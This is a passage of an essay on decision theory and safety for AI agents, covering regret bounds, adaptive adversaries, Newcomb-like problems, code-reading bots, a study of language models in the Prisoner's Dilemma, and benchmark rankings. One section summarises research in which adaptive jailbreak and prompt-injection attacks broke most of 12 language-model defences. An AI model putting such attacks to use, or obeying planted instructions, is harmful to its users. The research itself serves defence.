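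Plaut and colleagues extended this to infinitely many states, where an agent may never see the same situation twice. Their agent asks the mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Both its average regret per step and its rate of asking fall to zero, even though some mistakes are permanent. Regret here is relative to the mentor, so low regret doesn't imply good performance if the mentor is mediocre.

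Learning can also be very slow. If n numbers are needed to describe a situation, the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Cutting the bound on average regret to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 10²² times as many when n is 10.

An agent without a mentor may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that, in each situation, either abstains for a reward of 0 or follows a ready-made policy, whose reward is at most 1 but which may do unlimited harm. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The paper's cautious agent tries the policy only within a limited distance of the familiar cases, and its average regret shrinks to zero if the situations are all drawn from one fixed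 distribution.

They also show why caution has limits. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar, and the policy's reward is either 1 in every situation or −999 in every situation. If the agent always abstains, it might miss a total reward of 1,000, but if it tries the policy even once, it might lose 999. No algorithm can keep regret low in both cases, for much the same reason that none can choose safely between the two doors.

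An agent that starts out knowing some safe states can explore outwards from them. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent enters a new state only if it can infer that the state is safe from its measurements elsewhere and a limit on how fast safety can change. Suppose safety scores must stay above 0 and change by at most 2 per unit of distance. If a tested state scores at least 3, then every state within 1.5 units is safe. The designer can set in advance the probability that the agent stays safe at every step.

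Assuming a mentor, a harmless option or a limit on how fast things change is much easier to justify than assigning exact probabilities to every possible environment. But the agent can't check such an assumption by trial and error, because trying things is safe only if the assumption holds. The designer therefore still has to assume something about which environments the agent will meet.

### Environments that remember

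Traps also arise when other agents respond to what an agent has done. The usual measure of learning in repeated play compares the player's total loss with what some fixed action would have cost. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the usual comparison changes only the player's current move and leaves the past as it was. If f_t is the loss in round t, the player's moves are x₁, x₂ and so on, and y is the alternative action, ordinary regret compares

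Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) with Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y).

The second sum describes an odd case where the player plays y but the opponent keeps reacting to the original moves. Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which replaces that sum with Σ f_t(y, …, y), the loss if the player had actually played y all along.

Suppose a player chooses left or right for 100 rounds against an opponent that remembers only the first move. The player loses nothing in the first round, then loses 1 in every later round if the first move was left and nothing if it was right, whatever the later moves are. A player who starts with left therefore has a total loss of 99. Its ordinary regret is zero, because changing its move in any single round would not have reduced that round's loss, but its policy regret is 99.

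For any player, some opponent of this kind punishes whichever first move the player is more likely to make. If the player has two moves to choose from, its expected policy regret against that opponent is at least 49.5, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A player can recover from a mistake if its opponent has a short memory. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day, and the predictor expects it to do what it did the day before. An agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,000 a day after the first day. Its ordinary regret is zero, because the opaque box is already empty each time it chooses. Its policy regret is $999,000 a day, because an agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this comparison, since today's choice causes tomorrow's prediction.

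The agent can learn which action is better by repeating each action for a batch of rounds and treating the batch's average result as a single observation. With batches of 100 days, taking both boxes averages $11,000 a day if the agent took one box in the previous batch, while taking one box averages $990,000 a day even if the agent took both in the previous batch. Any bandit algorithm that compares these averages will soon settle on one box.

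Arora and colleagues prove that batching works against any opponent whose memory covers a fixed number of rounds, even if the player doesn't know that number. If the original algorithm's regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds played, the batched version's policy regret grows as the two-thirds power of the number played. Ignoring constants, policy regret is then about 10,000 over a million rounds, or 0.01 per round.

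More complicated games need more restrictions on the opponent. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) considers games in which play also changes the state of the world. It shows that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent's memory is unlimited or its way of responding changes over time. Even when neither is the case, learning remains hard if the player has a vast number of strategies. The paper recovers square-root policy regret by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar strategies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) likewise assumes that the opponent responds by a fixed rule that depends only on the player's last few policies.

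### When the standards agree

If an agent can learn quickly enough, it hardly matters whether its designers aim for the best average payoff or the best guarantee. Suppose a procedure's average regret per step is at most r on every problem in the class. On each problem, it then earns at most r less per step than any rival. Its average payoff is therefore within r of the best under any prior, and its worst payoff is within r of the best guarantee. If r is tiny, the procedure nearly meets all three standards (average payoff, worst-case payoff and regret), and designers don't need to agree on a prior.

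Bandit problems can meet this condition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a worst-case regret of order √(km) for k arms over m steps. With ten arms and a million steps, that is about 0.003 per step. With the two doors, r cannot fall below one half, however long the agent runs.

The argument also requires the designer to care about late steps as much as early ones. If each step counts nine tenths as much as the one before, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight. An agent that behaves badly for those steps and perfectly afterwards is asymptotically optimal, but it may have lost nearly all the value its designer wanted. The agent's behaviour in those early steps depends mostly on its prior, even if it can undo every mistake.

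## Which problems AI agents will face

If an agent has to do well from its first steps, its designer needs some idea of which problems it will face. One commenter on drnickbone's post thought it more useful to ask which problems agents will face than which problems are fair. People don't know the answer yet and may know more later, so the commenter advised against committing to a formal decision theory in advance. On this view, people and their agents should keep the ability to reason about decision theory the way philosophers do now.

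Other readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* disagreed about how much contrived problems can teach. One wrote that when an all-powerful predictor is working against you, "it's time to hang up your hat and go home", because no strategy will help. Another replied that such a problem becomes worrying when some rival wins both on it and in ordinary life. An agent that always does the opposite of a conventional reasoner takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it does badly when choosing between different amounts of cake.

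The advice not to fix an agent's decision theory is hard to follow, because an AI agent comes out of training with some way of choosing, whether or not anybody picked it. An agent that is free to revise its theory is also following a decision procedure, which others can exploit. For example, a blackmailer might foresee that the agent will revise its theory and pay once it is threatened. So the designer still has to ask which problems are likely, and there is now some evidence about that.

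### Agents that others can run in advance

Anyone with a copy of an AI agent can put it in a situation, watch what it does, erase its memory and try again, which nobody can do with a person. Developers do this whenever they test a model, and people who will later bargain with a model's users can do it by buying access to the same model. Newcomb's predictor would need no mysterious powers to predict an AI agent if it could run the same program with a good guess at the agent's instructions.

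Suppose a shopping agent wants a concert ticket that is worth $90 to its user. A pliable version pays any price up to $90, and a stubborn version refuses to pay more than $60. A seller whose costs are $50 and who can run a copy of the agent will charge the pliable version $90 and the stubborn one $60, so the stubborn version gains its user $30 and the pliable one gains nothing. If a seller has a fixed price of $80, the pliable version gains $10 and the stubborn one gets no ticket. If all sellers are of these two kinds, the stubborn version does better on average when more than a quarter of them run copies. I know of no survey that measures this share, which would be more useful to a designer than another thought experiment.

 

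Some agents protect themselves by randomising. In the ten-box problem, this failed because Omega could read the agent's exact probabilities. Anyone who downloads a language model can read its exact probabilities for a one-word answer, since the model computes a probability for every possible next word. If the model reasons at length before answering, there are too many possible chains of reasoning to add up their probabilities, so a predictor has to estimate the answer's probability from repeated runs.

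A predictor may also base its prediction on common agents rather than the one it faces. In a variant from the discussion of drnickbone's post, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a causal agent or a timeless one, and fills Box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. The timeless agent takes only Box B and averages $500,000. The causal agent takes both boxes and averages $501,000 (the comment gives $500,500 by mistake). Another commenter objected that the causal agent is still making a mistake. Taking only Box B raises either agent's own average by $499,000, whatever the other agent does. A developer should therefore build the one-boxer to earn as much as possible, but not if the only goal is to beat the competition.

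Near-copies are harder to deal with. The same discussion imagines two programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a comment giving the program's name. If Omega simulates Alice, Alice has to take one box, but Bob can determine that it isn't the simulated program and safely take both. A commenter worried that programs that distinguish themselves this way would also stop cooperating with each other. The reply was that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each program faces a twin with a different name, so the two are in the same position and can still reach the same decision. Two copies of one language model with instructions from different users are in a similar position, though their instructions may matter much more than a name.

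### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet each gets less if both defect than if both cooperate.

CliqueBot is the simplest cooperative one of the code-reading programs that Barasz and colleagues study. It cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots with different code defect against each other even if they implement the same idea. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. FairBot's definition guarantees that if there is a proof that the two cooperate, then they do. By Löb's theorem, this guarantee is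 enough for such a proof to exist, which both FairBots find.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot misses the payoff of 3 it would get by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The last column of the table shows an invented opponent that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot.

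| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Invented opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

PrudentBot would dominate FairBot without the last column, but neither dominates when it is included. FairBot then has the higher average if the invented opponent is more common than CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues report several obstacles to defining a best program of this kind, much like those Anderlini and Canning had found earlier for other programs that read each other's code. The theorems show that transparent agents can cooperate safely, but choosing which program to send into a market also requires some facts about who else is there.

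### Language models and similar opponents

Language models can respond to loose evidence about each other, though they do not search for proofs. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They collected ten answers for each decision. When told nothing about similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

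| Model | What happened as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level, including 100 per cent |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its answers throughout, cooperating slightly more often at higher levels |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most (70 per cent of the time) at 80 per cent similarity, then fell back to zero |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from always defecting to always cooperating, which they reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent |

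The models' written reasoning suggests that self-interest drove most of this. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, as causal decision theory recommends. Other models read the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and used that probability in their calculations.

Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium based on that second line of thought. Suppose both players plan to cooperate and one considers defecting. If the other would also switch with probability b, defecting is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b with the payoffs above. Cooperating is worth 2, so the plan is stable when b is at least one half. At b = 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's choice as fixed, and at b = 1 the players are exact copies. The paper proves that in such a two-player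 equilibrium, each player's payoff is at most (1 − b) times the range of possible payoffs below the best they could get by both following the same strategy. At 95 per cent similarity, the shortfall is at most 0.15. With ten players at the same similarity, the bound rises to 37 per cent of the range, and the models also had much more trouble cooperating in larger groups.

These results give some reason to take Newcomb-like problems seriously, since several models do better against models like themselves when they reason roughly as evidential decision theory recommends. This tendency may be growing, as Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and co-authors had first found this pattern using a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. But a model's answers about decision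 theory may not match what it does when a user's money is at stake.

The models were also easy to mislead. The source of the similarity score made little difference, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. When models judged another model's reasoning themselves, they systematically rated it as highly similar to their own. An opponent that faked a similarity score of 100 per cent and then defected would get a payoff of 3 and leave the cooperator with 0. A better test would compare the stated similarity with how often the two agents actually make the same choice, in trades where one of them has a reason to lie.

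### Opponents that adapt

Security researchers have better evidence about opponents that study an agent before they act. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models. Some target jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get harmful material out of a model. Others target prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email.

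The defences' developers had mostly tested them on fixed lists of known attacks, or on automated attacks that ignored the defence. Most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues instead let attackers tailor their attacks to each defence and use a lot of computing power. They used three families of automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the success rate rose above 90 per cent. For two defences that change the prompt's wording, it rose from as low as 1 per cent on the fixed test to more than 95 per cent.

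These attackers build something close to an evil problem. The study is therefore evidence against using a list of past attacks as a prior. Suppose a defence fails against 1 per cent of old attacks and 95 per cent of adapted ones. It fails about 1.9 per cent of the time overall if one attacker in a hundred adapts, and 10.4 per cent of the time if one in ten does. That share is unlikely to stay constant, because anyone can reuse an attack that works. A designer who averages under a prior can allow for this, but only by predicting how attackers will respond to a defence they haven't seen yet.

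Maximin has trouble choosing among the 12 defences, even though this result seems to favour it. If a determined attacker gets through all of them, they have nearly the same worst case, so maximin ranks a defence that stops ordinary attacks about the same as one that stops nothing. Comparing them by regret does separate them, for the same reason as with Savage's ladder. The comparison changes if the designer also considers an agent that reads nothing from outside, which no planted email can fool but which is useless for handling email.

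Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they warn that their figures can't be compared across defences. Success rates after an hour, a day and a month of effort would be more useful to a designer, along with an estimate of how many real attackers spend that long. None of the 12 defences they examined proved robust, including the three that train the model on attacks. Regret-based training has a similar weakness, because its guarantee covers only the situations that the training adversary can reach.

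### Which tasks count

Most agents spend most of their time on ordinary work, and even there the ranking depends on what goes into the test. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| Model | Overall index | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
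| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

A company that scores models by a weighted average of the two columns should prefer Fable 5.1 if software engineering gets more than 40 per cent of the weight, and GPT-6 Astra if it gets less. At exactly 40 per cent, the two models tie. But the company shouldn't rely much on margins this small. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 on the overall index, two points higher than Lee did.

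Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65 per cent of the requirements on these tasks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a gap between their successors, with GPT-6.2 Astra 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index.

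Another test from the same month puts GPT-6.2 Astra first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. It has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They argue that a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most, rather than select fields by their share of the economy. They deliberately leave out government and real estate. That is reasonable for tracking the frontier, but it makes the test a poor guide for a land registry that wants to buy an agent.

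Hong and colleagues adjusted even the October test to what models could do, dropping a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping tasks once a model masters them keeps a test difficult, but the model's score then leaves out those tasks. A user who needs a lot of basic charts would want the task included.

How agents rank also depends on how their work is scored. None of the six models in the November test met the employee standard, so a manager who counts only finished work would rank them all equal. A manager willing to correct drafts would care about the 17 points. Hong and colleagues lean towards counting only finished work, since a human employee who handed in any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision.

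All of this favours designers who average and state their weights, but the evidence is weaker than the 17-point gap suggests. The October test had only 11 tasks, so two tasks are enough to produce an 18-point gap if one model gets full marks on both and the other gets zero. The models also differ far more in skill than in decision theory, so these rankings don't show whether a causal agent would earn more than an evidential one. The weights behind the rankings are far from the equal weights of the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all the models would tie.

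A company could get better weights from a log of what its users ask for and an estimate of how bad each kind of failure would be. It could apply those weights if testers published a score for each task. The log would help least with sellers who run copies of the agent and attackers who study it, because many of them will appear only after the agent is in use.
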